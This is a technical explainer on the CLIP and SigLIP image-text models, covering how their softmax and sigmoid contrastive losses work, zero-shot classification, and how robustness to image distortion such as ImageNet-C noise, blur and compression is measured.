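# CLIP and SigLIP: contrastive image-text pretraining and zero-shot classification under image distortion

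## Background: shared image and text embeddings, and what counts as distortion

CLIP and SigLIP are two families of computer vision models that relate pictures to text. OpenAI published CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, in 2021, and Google DeepMind followed with SigLIP in 2023. Both learned from very large collections of captioned web images, and both can sort pictures into categories without labelled examples of those categories. Many of the pictures people give these models are grainy, out of focus, heavily compressed or tiny. Accuracy falls on those pictures, but how large the drop appears depends a good deal on what counts as distortion and which measure is used.

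### Turning pictures and sentences into comparable numbers

Each model consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, which is a list of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns a piece of text into an embedding of the same size. Geometrically, an embedding is an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Both models scale every arrow to length 1, so only its direction carries information. Pictures and texts share the same space, so after training, the embeddings of a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" should point in similar directions.

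Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. For embeddings of length 1, it equals the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The score is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For example, in two dimensions instead of hundreds, an image might have the embedding (0.8, 0.6), the dog text (0.6, 0.8) and a truck text (−0.6, 0.8). The image scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 against the dog text and −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 against the truck text, so the answer is "dog".

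To classify images with CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, wrote a text for every class, embedded each text once, and assigned each image to the class whose text embedding was most similar to the image's. They called this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled training images for the task. SigLIP, introduced by Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, keeps the two encoders and the comparison but changes the training loss, the formula that measures the networks' errors during training.

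An ordinary image classifier works differently at the last step. Its designers fix the list of labels in advance, often the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The network learns a set of weights for each label from examples, so adding a label requires new examples and more training. When researchers tested ImageNet classifiers on video frames that included a "person" class, they had to pool the scores for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver, because ImageNet has no general "person" category. With CLIP, Radford and colleagues could write the word "person" instead. They describe the text encoder as generating the weights that an ordinary classifier would have had to learn.

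Distorting an image, for example by blurring it, changes its embedding but not the embeddings of the class texts. The predicted class changes if another class text then scores higher than the one that originally scored highest.

### What counts as distortion

A distortion, which most of the literature calls a "corruption", is a change to a test image that leaves its correct label the same. For example, a blurred photo of a dog is still labelled "dog". *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes this statistically as a change in the distribution of the images but not in the relation between image and label. Because the label comes from the original picture, a strong enough distortion can make it impossible to recover. Li and colleagues set the hardest level of their benchmark so that either people or a standard vision model did no better than guessing.

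Researchers also use the word "robustness" for three other problems, and results about those problems don't automatically carry over to distortion.

In a natural distribution shift, the test images are unmodified but come from a different source, such as sketches or new photographs of familiar objects in odd places. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) distinguished these shifts from synthetic ones, which are made by altering existing images. They tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. Among models with extra training data or a special robustness technique, robustness to distortions correlated only weakly (r = 0.24) with robustness to ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected using ImageNet's original procedure. Much of CLIP's reputation for robustness comes from its results on natural shifts. Radford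 and colleagues reported that it closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on seven such test sets. None of the seven consists of deliberately blurred or noisy pictures, so the figure is poor evidence of how CLIP handles blur or noise.

An attacker creates an adversarial perturbation by searching for the small change to an image that is most likely to fool a particular classifier, whereas a distortion such as camera shake has no target. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) define robustness to distortion as the probability that the classifier is right, averaged over the distortions likely to occur. They define adversarial robustness as the probability that it is right under the worst perturbation within a size limit. A model can cope well with camera shake and still be easy to attack.

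Training noise is damage to the data a model learns from. Zhai and colleagues replaced some training images with random pixels and some captions with random tokens, and shuffled some of the image-caption pairings. Models trained with SigLIP's loss kept their lead over models trained with CLIP's loss as the damage increased. The experiment did not vary the quality of the test images, so it does not show that SigLIP handles noisy photographs better.

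### ImageNet-C

The standard test of robustness to distortion is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built by applying 15 types of distortion to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity. This gives 75 distorted versions of the validation set.

| Group | Types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
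| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Most of these distortions imitate something that happens to real cameras. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and frost forms when ice crystals coat a lens. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, also lists low-light sensor noise, compression artefacts and defocus blur as common in real images. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the severities as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing". They saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture from the Gaussian noise set also has a trace of JPEG damage.

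Three of the types show how differently distortions treat fine detail.

- Gaussian noise adds a separate random number, drawn from a bell curve, to each pixel value. Across a large patch the additions mostly cancel, so broad areas of light and dark survive. Neighbouring pixels now differ for no reason, though, and the speckle drowns textures such as fur or fabric.
- Defocus blur replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels around it. Edges soften, and detail smaller than the averaging area disappears. Engineers call this a low-pass filter: slow changes across the image pass through and rapid ones do not. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) connects this loss of high-frequency detail with earlier findings that many vision models lean heavily on texture.
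- JPEG compression cuts the image into small square blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the amounts, usually the fine patterns most roughly. Faint texture vanishes. At strong settings, block boundaries and ripples appear that were never in the scene.

Noise adds false detail, blur removes true detail, and JPEG compression does some of each. Low resolution also removes true detail, much as blur does. In *LR0.FM*, Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025) shrank test images to as little as 16 by 16 pixels and then enlarged them to the model's input size, which restores the pixel count but none of the lost detail.

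Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on ImageNet-C's distortions, so that the benchmark would test how a model handles distortions it has not seen. But Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, and easily found pictures with the same sorts of noise, blur and JPEG artefacts. For models trained on web-scale data, ImageNet-C is still a fair test of accuracy on distorted images, but a high score no longer shows that a model can handle unfamiliar distortions.

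### Measuring the damage

Suppose a hypothetical classifier A labels 60% of clean images correctly but only 30% of distorted ones, while a second, B, labels 70% of clean images correctly and 33% of distorted ones.

B has the higher distorted accuracy, which is the share of distorted images a model gets right. A has the smaller absolute drop, which is clean accuracy minus distorted accuracy, losing 30 percentage points while B loses 37. A also has the higher retained accuracy, which is distorted accuracy divided by clean accuracy, at 50% against 47%. B is still the better choice for someone who has to label distorted photographs, because it gets more of them right. Retained accuracy is more useful to a researcher studying how well a model's performance holds up under distortion.

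Retained accuracy is also misleading when a model's clean accuracy is close to chance. Guessing among 100 classes is right 1% of the time, and distortion is unlikely to push accuracy much below that. Pathak and colleagues give the example of ALBEF, an image-text model that identified 2.7% of aircraft types correctly at full resolution. At 16 by 16 pixels it scored 1%, which is chance, yet its retained accuracy was 37%, among the highest in their comparison. Their correction multiplies retained accuracy by 1 − exp(−200g²), where g is the gap between clean accuracy and chance. For ALBEF, g is 0.017, which reduces the 37% to about 2%. For a model 20 points or more above chance, the factor is practically 1.

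Mean corruption error, or mCE, deals with another difficulty, which is that some distortions are simply harder than others. Hendrycks and Dietterich take a model's error rates on one distortion type, add them up over the five severities, and divide by the same sum for a reference model:

CE(type) = (sum of the model's errors) / (sum of the reference model's errors)

The average over all 15 types is the mCE, and lower is better. The reference model was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, so its mCE is 100% by definition. The formula does not include clean accuracy, so B has the better mCE. If the reference model errs on 80% of the distorted images, A scores 70/80, or 88%, and B scores 67/80, or 84%. A variant, relative mCE, replaces each error rate with its increase over the model's clean error, and A scores better on it.

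The mCE and relative mCE also rank some real models differently. ResNet-50, a much more accurate classifier than AlexNet, has an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105%. It makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on distorted images but loses slightly more accuracy to distortion. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on photographs of manufactured objects, where CLIP had the better mCE and SigLIP had the better relative error. The CLIP model was also larger, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training loss. The paper uses CLIP as the reference model, so its mCE values aren't comparable with those from the original benchmark. Relative error can also become very large when the reference model's accuracy barely declines. On the paper's driving images, ALIGN, another image-text model, had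 an mCE of 1.05, close to CLIP's 1.00, but a relative error of 10.39.

Effective robustness starts from the observation that models with higher clean accuracy usually have higher accuracy on harder images as well. Taori and colleagues fit a curve to a set of ordinary models that predicts accuracy on the harder test set from clean accuracy. A model's effective robustness is what remains after subtracting the prediction:

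effective robustness = actual accuracy on the harder set − accuracy predicted from clean accuracy

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) describes this as a model's vertical distance above the line of ImageNet-trained models. Whether A or B scores higher depends on the slope of that line. If ordinary models with 60% and 70% clean accuracy typically reach 30% and 40% on distorted images, A scores 0 and B scores −7 points. If the line is nearly flat and predicts 30% and 31%, A still scores 0 but B scores +2.

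| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted accuracy | 30% | 33% | B |
| Absolute drop | 30 points | 37 points | A |
| Retained accuracy | 50% | 47% | A |
| Corruption error (reference errs on 80%) | 88% | 84% | B |
| Effective robustness (predictions 30% and 40%) | 0 points | −7 points | A |

The choice of clean test set can also bias effective robustness. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared ImageNet classifiers with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The CLIP models looked more robust when the clean test was ImageNet, but the ImageNet classifiers looked more robust when it was drawn from YFCC. A model tends to score lower on a clean test that doesn't match its training data, so the curve predicts a lower score under shift,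 which is easier to exceed. When Shi and colleagues based the prediction on both clean tests, much of CLIP's apparent advantage disappeared. Their experiments concern natural shifts, but the same problem can affect any comparison of CLIP with SigLIP under distortion, because the released models were trained on different data.

Some measures of a distortion's effect need no correct labels. Koddenbrock and colleagues count how often a distortion changes the model's answer, so a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer scores well. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) instead measures the angles between embeddings, and one of its scores is the smallest cosine similarity between any two altered versions of the same image. A wide angle shows that the image embedding has moved a long way, but whether the answer changes depends on where the embeddings of the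 class texts lie. The same class may remain closest after a large move away from all of them, while even a small move can change the answer if two classes have similar embeddings, as two breeds of dog might.

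## How CLIP learns: choosing the right caption from a batch

CLIP learns by matching images with captions. At each training step it processes a batch of captioned images, and its loss is low when each image's embedding is much more similar to the embedding of its own caption than to those of the other captions in the batch. Radford and colleagues first tried the harder task of training a network to predict the exact words of each caption. That network learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted only which words occurred, not their order. Replacing word prediction with caption matching made learning more efficient by another factor of four.

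### One training step

A step begins with a batch of N image-caption pairs.

1. The two encoders produce a list of numbers for every image and every caption. At this stage the image lists and the text lists may differ in length.
2. Two learned matrices, one for images and one for texts, convert the lists to a common length. This is the linear projection.
3. Dividing each list by its length as an arrow gives an embedding of length 1.
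4. The dot product of every image embedding with every text embedding fills an N by N table of cosine similarities, with a row for each image and a column for each caption. The N entries on the diagonal belong to positive pairs (an image and its own caption), and the other N² − N belong to negative pairs.
5. The loss formula turns the table into one number, and the training algorithm adjusts both encoders, both matrices and the scale t to make that number smaller.

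Call the embedding of image i xᵢ and the embedding of caption j yⱼ. Their cosine similarity is sᵢⱼ = xᵢ · yⱼ. The softmax function turns the similarities in a row into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢⱼ = exp(t·sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(t·sᵢₖ)

Here Σₖ means a sum over all N captions, and t is the scale, a positive number that CLIP learns along with everything else. Many papers use the temperature τ = 1/t instead. The value pᵢⱼ is the probability that caption j belongs to image i. Going down a column gives the reverse, the probability that image i belongs to caption j:

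qᵢⱼ = exp(t·sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(t·sₖⱼ)

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer, so it is 0 for complete certainty and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. CLIP's softmax loss averages the cross-entropy over all rows and all columns:

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ (log pᵢᵢ + log qᵢᵢ)

Only the diagonal entries are correct matches, so *CLIP → SigLIP 2* (Xia and Liu, 2026) describes training as learning the diagonal of the batch. Each row is also a small zero-shot classification problem, with the captions as class descriptions. Radford and colleagues point out that, with their batch size, every step is effectively a new classification task with 32,768 classes and one example of each.

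### Why the similarities need a scale

Suppose a batch has three pairs, with a cosine similarity of 0.3 for every positive pair and 0.2 for every negative pair. At t = 10, the probability of the right caption is

exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(2) + exp(2)) = 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4 + 7.4) ≈ 0.58

At t = 100, the same similarities give a probability of 0.9999. The loss falls from 0.55 to about 0.0001, even though the encoders are no better. In a larger batch, the right caption is compared with many more wrong ones, so the same gap of 0.1 gives it a much lower probability.

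| Scale t | Probability of the right caption, 3 pairs | Same similarities, 32,768 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.00008 |
| 14.3 | 0.68 | 0.00013 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.40 |

Without a scale, CLIP could not assign a high probability to the right caption in a batch of that size. Two cosine similarities can differ by at most 2, and at t = 1 even that gap would give the right caption a probability of about 0.0002.

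Radford and colleagues started t at about 14.3 (a temperature of 0.07) and let training change it. For one row, the slope of the loss with respect to t is the average similarity, weighted by the probabilities pᵢⱼ, minus the similarity of the positive pair. In the three-pair example at t = 10, the slope is 0.258 − 0.3 = −0.042, so a larger t would reduce the loss. As the encoders improve, more rows have a negative slope, so t tends to rise. They capped t at 100 because they found that training became unstable otherwise.

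The large released models seem to have reached the cap. *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (2024) found a final temperature of exactly 0.01, or t = 100, in every CLIP model it examined. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) trained 60 CLIP models on much smaller collections of about 3 million and 12 million captioned images, and their scales ended lower, between 57 and 92.

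A high scale also works well for further training of a finished model. In *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026), the loss stayed high for 3,000 steps with t fixed at 14, fell furthest at 100, and ended slightly higher at 142 and 200. These differences partly reflect the loss formula, which contains t and can therefore give very different losses for the same embeddings. *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* provides better evidence, because temperatures above 0.01 made the model itself worse.

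The high scale may keep the gaps between right and wrong pairs small, because training does little to widen a gap of 0.1 if it already makes the loss tiny. *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023) compared CLIP models trained at fixed temperatures of 0.07 and 0.01 and found smaller gaps at 0.01. A smaller gap could make it easier for a distortion to give a wrong text the highest score. However, the experiment used ordinary captioned photographs, and the outcome would also depend on how much the distortion changes the similarities.

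### Why the hardest wrong captions dominate

A hard negative is a wrong caption that scores almost as high as the right one, or higher. The gradient, which gives the direction and strength of each adjustment, shows why these captions have the most influence. For the loss of a single row, the slopes are:

- with respect to the positive pair's similarity: −t(1 − pᵢᵢ)
- with respect to the similarity of wrong caption j: t·pᵢⱼ

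Training raises the similarity of the positive pair and lowers those of the negatives, each in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that similarity. Wang and Liu (2020) observe in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* that the upward push on the positive pair equals the sum of the downward pushes on the negatives. Each negative's share of that sum grows exponentially with its similarity.

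If the right caption instead scores 0.3 and the two wrong ones score 0.25 and 0.15, the caption at 0.25 receives 73% of the downward push at t = 10 and 99.995% at t = 100. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) shows that the image embedding moves towards its own caption and away from a weighted average of the wrong captions, with the largest weights on those that score highest. The encoders therefore learn much more from a photograph of a husky when the wrong caption describes a wolf than when it describes a bridge.

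Wang and Liu tested both extremes of temperature with models trained on images alone. As the temperature approaches zero, only the hardest negative counts, and a model trained with that version of the loss learned nothing useful. As the temperature grows without limit, all negatives count equally. The resulting models were clearly worse than ordinary ones, but became competitive when training used explicitly selected hard negatives. Concentrating on hard negatives therefore seems to be an important part of why the loss works, at least up to a point.

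Some hard negatives are captions that fit the image. A batch of 32,768 web images may well contain two photographs of golden retrievers, each of which could take the other's caption. The loss still treats the swapped captions as errors, an assumption that Zhai and colleagues call "noisy and imperfect". Because these captions score high, they are among those the loss pushes away from the image most strongly. Wang and Liu found a related trade-off in their image-only models, where a temperature of 0.07 spread the embeddings out evenly, while 0.2 left images of the same class closer together.

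### Only relative similarity counts

Adding a constant c to every similarity in a row multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(t·c). The factor cancels, so the row's probabilities and loss stay the same. For example, a row with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 gives the same loss as one with 0.3 and 0.2. The column losses can change, because one entry in each column has changed, but adding c to the entire table leaves the whole loss unchanged.

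*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) reaches the same result through probability theory. The softmax loss, also called InfoNCE, lets CLIP learn how many times more often an image and a text occur together than they would by chance, but only up to an unknown constant factor.

A cosine similarity of 0.3 is therefore little evidence of whether a caption fits an image unless it is compared with the similarities for other captions. Similarly, if blurring a photograph lowered its similarity to every class text by 0.1, the predicted class would not change.

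### The original data and encoders

Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-text pairs from public websites in a dataset called WebImageText. They searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 queries, mostly words and names from Wikipedia, and took at most 20,000 pairs per query to limit the share of common subjects. They trained both encoders from random weights, making 32 passes through the data in batches of 32,768 pairs, or roughly 390,000 steps. The largest vision transformer took 12 days to train on 256 GPUs.

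Many training recipes also alter the images during training, a practice called data augmentation. CLIP's only augmentation was to resize each image and cut out a random square. It did not add blur, noise, colour changes or compression, so any such damage in the training images was already there when Radford and colleagues collected them.

They trained eight image encoders, of which five were ResNets and three were vision transformers. ResNets are convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across the image so that each layer combines information from neighbouring areas. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) adapted the design of vision transformers from language models. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and handles them much as a language model handles words.

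In ViT-B/16, for example, the B stands for "Base", the model's size, and 16 is the width of a patch in pixels. An input of 224 × 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers, which a learned matrix converts into a vector. The model then adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position.

It then adds one extra vector, the class token, to the front of the sequence. The class token starts out the same for every image. In each of the 12 layers, an operation called attention updates every vector with information from all the others, so the class token gradually accumulates information from the whole image. CLIP uses the token's final state to represent the image and projects it into the space that images and texts share.

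| Image encoder | Input size (pixels) | Patch size (pixels) | Number of patches | Embedding length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 224 × 224 | 32 × 32 | 49 | 512 |
| ViT-B/16 | 224 × 224 | 16 × 16 | 196 | 512 |
| ViT-L/14 | 224 × 224 | 14 × 14 | 256 | 768 |
| ViT-L/14@336px | 336 × 336 | 14 × 14 | 576 | 768 |

The last model in the table is ViT-L/14 trained for one more pass through the data with higher-resolution images. Radford and colleagues found it the best of their models, and they usually mean this one by "CLIP".

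If a photograph is shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels and enlarged to 224 by 224, each pixel of the small image becomes a 14 by 14 square. That is the size of a ViT-L/14 patch, so each patch holds about one pixel's worth of information. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that convolutional networks are built to treat nearby pixels as related in every layer, while a vision transformer has to learn almost all spatial relations from its training data.

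The text encoder is also a transformer. In the smaller models it has 12 layers and 63 million parameters (learned numbers). It converts the caption to lower case, splits it into at most 76 words or pieces of words, and takes the final state at an end-of-text marker as its output. Radford and colleagues enlarged it less than the image encoder because CLIP's accuracy depended less on the text encoder's size. Char and colleagues later found that a large text encoder can worsen results. With an 86-million-parameter image encoder, their models averaged 38.1% over 30 zero-shot tasks when the text encoder had 18 million parameters, 37.7% when it had the standard 63 million, and 37.0% when it had 145 million. They trained these models on only 12 million pairs and attributed the decline to overfitting, so the best size may be larger for a model trained on web-scale data.

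### OpenCLIP

OpenAI released CLIP's trained weights but kept the training data private. OpenCLIP is an open reproduction that includes both the training software and the models researchers have made with it. For *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022), Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues used the software to train CLIP models on LAION-400M and on LAION-2B, a public collection of 2.3 billion English image-text pairs. The software is still being updated, and piwheels' *open-clip-torch* page lists a new version from 10 November 2026.

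Cherti and colleagues followed OpenAI's recipe closely, using the same softmax loss and vision transformer designs but larger batches of 86,000 to 88,000 pairs. Their ViT-L/14 reached 75.2% on ImageNet, almost the same as the 75.5% of OpenAI's version. But on a test of matching photographs to captions, the right photograph was among its top five results 71.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's. Varying the batch size from 32,000 upwards changed results by only 0.2 to 0.5%, so they suspect that the training data caused the difference. Since two models with the same loss and architecture can differ by ten points on one task, a gap of that size between a CLIP and a SigLIP model would not, by itself, be evidence about their losses.

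OpenCLIP depends partly on the original CLIP. According to *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023), LAION's creators used OpenAI's released CLIP models to filter the image-text pairs in LAION-2B. If those models gave blurry photographs low scores against their true captions, for example, the filter would have removed some of the pairs that could have taught OpenCLIP to handle blur.

### The loss never compares an image with its distorted copy

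CLIP's softmax loss and SigLIP's loss both compare images only with texts, so neither directly rewards an encoder for giving a photograph and its blurred copy the same embedding. If either model's embeddings stay stable under distortion, the stability has to come from the training data, the augmentation or the design of the encoder.

Captions can indirectly teach the encoder to ignore some distortions. If the training data include sharp and blurry photographs of dogs with similar captions, training pulls both kinds towards similar texts. Random cropping has a similar effect, because over 32 passes the encoder receives different crops of a picture with the same caption. But a caption like "blurry photo of a dog" can have the opposite effect, because recording the blur in the embedding helps distinguish the image from those of other dogs in the batch, which lowers the loss.

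Radford and colleagues found this weakness when using an early CLIP model to search for duplicate images. Two copies of a picture with fine texture, such as fur or stripes, could have surprisingly low similarity because different software had resized them. They don't report how low, but the problem was common enough that they built a separate duplicate detector. They trained it on about 30 million images and altered copies of them, with changes such as cropping, shrinking and enlarging, slight rotation, JPEG compression and colour shifts. They used the same softmax loss with a fixed temperature of 0.07, but paired each image with its altered copy instead of a caption. By the end of training, the detector matched copies to originals with nearly 100% accuracy. Training with the softmax loss can therefore make an encoder ignore image damage if the positive pairs contain that damage.

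Later models added such comparisons to caption matching. *SLIP* (2021) adds to CLIP's loss a second one that rewards similar embeddings for differently altered versions of the same image. Xia and Liu list two image-only objectives among the additions in SigLIP 2 (2025). One, masked prediction, hides half of the image patches from the encoder and trains it to predict what a second network computes for those patches from the whole image.

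## How SigLIP learns: judging each pair separately

SigLIP starts from the same N by N table of cosine similarities as CLIP, but its loss treats each entry as a separate yes-or-no question about whether that image and text belong together. A batch of 16,384 pairs produces about 268 million such questions, and the answer is yes for only 16,384 of them.

### From similarity to loss

For image i and text j, SigLIP turns the cosine similarity sᵢⱼ into a score:

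scoreᵢⱼ = t·sᵢⱼ + b

The scale t does the same job as in CLIP. The bias b is a second learned number, which CLIP lacks. The sigmoid function then turns the score into the probability that the pair matches:

σ(score) = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 5 gives 0.993, and a score of −10 gives 0.000045, or about 1 in 22,000.

As in CLIP's loss, the cost is the cross-entropy. For a positive pair that is −log σ(score). For a negative pair it is −log σ(−score), because the probability of a non-match, 1 − σ(score), equals σ(−score). If zᵢⱼ is 1 for positive pairs and −1 for negative pairs, one formula covers both:

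L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ(zᵢⱼ·(t·sᵢⱼ + b))

The formula divides by N, not N², so L is the average loss per image, summed over that image's one positive pair and N − 1 negative pairs.

In the earlier batch of three pairs, positive pairs have a similarity of 0.3 and negative pairs 0.2. At t = 100 and b = −25, their scores are 5 and −5, each pair has a loss of 0.0067, and the batch loss is 0.02. If every similarity rises by 0.6, CLIP's softmax loss stays the same, because it depends only on differences within a row or column. In SigLIP, the negative pairs now score 55 and have a loss of 55 each, so the batch loss jumps to 110. Changing b to −85 would restore the original loss, but b is a single number for the whole model, so it can't compensate for one image whose similarities are all unusually high or low.

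Zhai and colleagues add b to the score in their pseudocode, as above, but subtract it in their printed equation. Only the pseudocode fits their starting value of b = −10. In the printed equation, that value would give every pair a score of 10 when the similarities are 0, so an untrained model would assign every pair a match probability close to 1.

### Why the loss needs a bias

Suppose that at the start of training every cosine similarity is 0, t = 10, and the batch size is 16,384. The table shows the losses for one image and the combined slope of the loss with respect to the scores, which determines how strongly training adjusts them.

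| | No bias | b = −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a match, for every pair | 0.5 | 0.000045 |
| Cost of the one positive pair | 0.69 | 10 |
| Cost of all 16,383 negatives | 11,356 | 0.74 |
| Upward push on the positive pair | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Downward push on all negatives together | 8,192 | 0.74 |

Without a bias, the negatives outweigh the positive pair by more than 16,000 to 1. The quickest way to reduce the loss is then to make every image dissimilar to every text, whatever they show. Zhai and colleagues describe large early steps spent correcting this imbalance. With b = −10, the positive pair and the combined negatives have nearly equal influence, so training can begin to separate matching pairs from the rest.

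The value −10 is close to what the batch size implies. In a batch of 16,384, only one text in 16,384 belongs to each image, so if a model gave every pair the same score, the best score would be −log(16,383), or −9.7. For a batch of 32,768, it would be −10.4.

Zhai and colleagues measured the effect by training base-size models on 900 million examples with a batch size of about 8,000 and testing them zero-shot on three image collections.

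| Bias | Starting scale | ImageNet | Pets | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, starting at −10 | 10 | 63.0% | 82.4% | 61.0% |
| None | 10 | 62.0% | 81.8% | 59.9% |
| Learned, starting at 0 | 10 | 61.7% | 79.9% | 59.0% |
| Learned, starting at −10 | 1 | 61.0% | 80.0% | 60.4% |
| Learned, starting at 0 | 1 | 53.7% | 73.2% | 53.8% |

The bias adds one percentage point on ImageNet, but only with a good starting value. A learned bias starting at 0 did slightly worse than no bias, which fits the explanation that the harm happens in the first steps.

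The bias can matter far more in other settings. *SigCLR* (Çağatan, 2024) used a sigmoid loss to train small networks on images alone, pairing two altered versions of each picture. When the embeddings were tested on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, accuracy with t fixed at 10 was 17.4% without a bias and 89.8% with a learned one. Unlike SigLIP, these networks worked better with a fixed t than with a learned one, so the best settings for captioned images don't necessarily suit other kinds of pairs.

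### Hard negatives still do most of the work

In SigLIP's loss, the push on each negative is t·σ(score), regardless of the other captions, whereas in CLIP's loss it depends on how the other captions in the row score. At t = 10, a SigLIP negative with a score of −2 receives a push of 1.2, while one with a score of −10 receives 0.00045, so hard negatives dominate as they do in CLIP.

Zhai and colleagues tested this by leaving negatives out of the loss. They used SigLiT, a variant that trains only the text encoder and keeps an already trained image encoder fixed. In a batch of about 16,000, each positive pair normally has about 16,000 negatives, and they cut this in stages to as few as 1.6. Removing negatives at random made the model worse, and keeping only the easiest ones did not work at all. Keeping only the hardest almost preserved accuracy. So the surplus of negatives seems to do little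 harm once the bias term offsets it at the start of training, and the model learns very little from most of it.

### Computing the loss in chunks

Large batches have to be split across many chips. In the softmax loss, the probability for one pair depends on every other similarity in its row or column, so a simple implementation copies all the embeddings to every chip and stores the full table. The sigmoid loss is a plain sum with one term per pair, which allows Zhai and colleagues to compute it in pieces:

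1. Each chip holds an equal share of the images and their texts, and adds up the costs of all pairs it can form from them. This block contains all of its positive pairs.
2. Each chip passes its text embeddings to a neighbour and receives another set. It computes the costs for its own images with the new texts, all of which are negatives.
3. The chips repeat step 2 until every image has met every text, and then add their totals together.

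"Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training" describes a model trained on 32 chips with a batch of about 32,000 image-text pairs. The full table of scores for such a batch has about a billion entries and takes up 4.3 gigabytes at four bytes each. The block that one chip computes at a time has about a million entries and takes up 4.2 megabytes.

Chunking changes the order of the additions but not the loss, so it doesn't by itself affect how the embeddings respond to distortion. Chunking also works for the softmax loss. *Breaking the Memory Barrier* (2024) describes a way to build up the softmax sums tile by tile without storing the full table.

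This saving let Zhai and colleagues fit a batch of 4,096 on four chips with the sigmoid loss, compared with only 2,048 with their softmax implementation. In their runs of 3 billion examples, a sigmoid model with the larger batch reached 65.3% on ImageNet, and a softmax model with the smaller batch reached 59.3%. A sigmoid model with the smaller batch scored 62.1%, so about half of the six-point gap comes from the batch size.

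### The two losses on the same data

The released CLIP and SigLIP models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the loss. For a fairer test, Zhai and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the English part of WebLI, Google's private collection of captioned web images. All of them had ViT-B/16 image encoders, base-size text encoders and 224 × 224 inputs. These are their zero-shot accuracies on ImageNet after 9 billion examples:

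| Batch size | Sigmoid loss | Softmax loss | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 68.4% | 66.6% | +1.8 |
| 8k | 70.6% | 69.4% | +1.2 |
| 16k | 72.3% | 71.7% | +0.6 |
| 32k | 73.4% | 72.9% | +0.5 |
| 98k | 73.0% | 73.2% | −0.2 |
| 307k | 71.6% | 72.6% | −1.0 |

The sigmoid loss outperforms the softmax loss with small batches, and the gap closes as the batches grow. In shorter runs with batches of 512, its lead was 3.8 points. The sigmoid models peak at a batch size of 32k and the softmax models at 98k, but their peaks are only 0.2 points apart. When Zhai and colleagues repeated a shorter 32k run five times, the sigmoid loss averaged 70.1% and the softmax loss 69.9%, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.1. With that much variation, a 0.2-point difference between two single runs could easily be chance.

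OpenAI's released ViT-B/16 CLIP scores 68.3% on ImageNet, and the released SigLIP with the same patch and input sizes scores 76.2%. The best softmax model trained on WebLI reached 73.2%, which is 4.9 points above OpenAI's model, without using the sigmoid loss. It also processed fewer pairs, 9 billion against 12.8 billion. Most of the 7.9-point difference between the released models must therefore come from something other than the loss, and the training data is an obvious candidate.

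Other groups have found even less advantage for the sigmoid loss. In *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and SigLIP models of many sizes on DataComp-1.4B, a public collection of 1.4 billion image-text pairs. For each kind of model, they fitted a curve showing how ImageNet error falls as training computation grows. The SigLIP curve was about the same as CLIP's or slightly worse, and they conclude that the sigmoid loss brings no benefit when the training data are the same.

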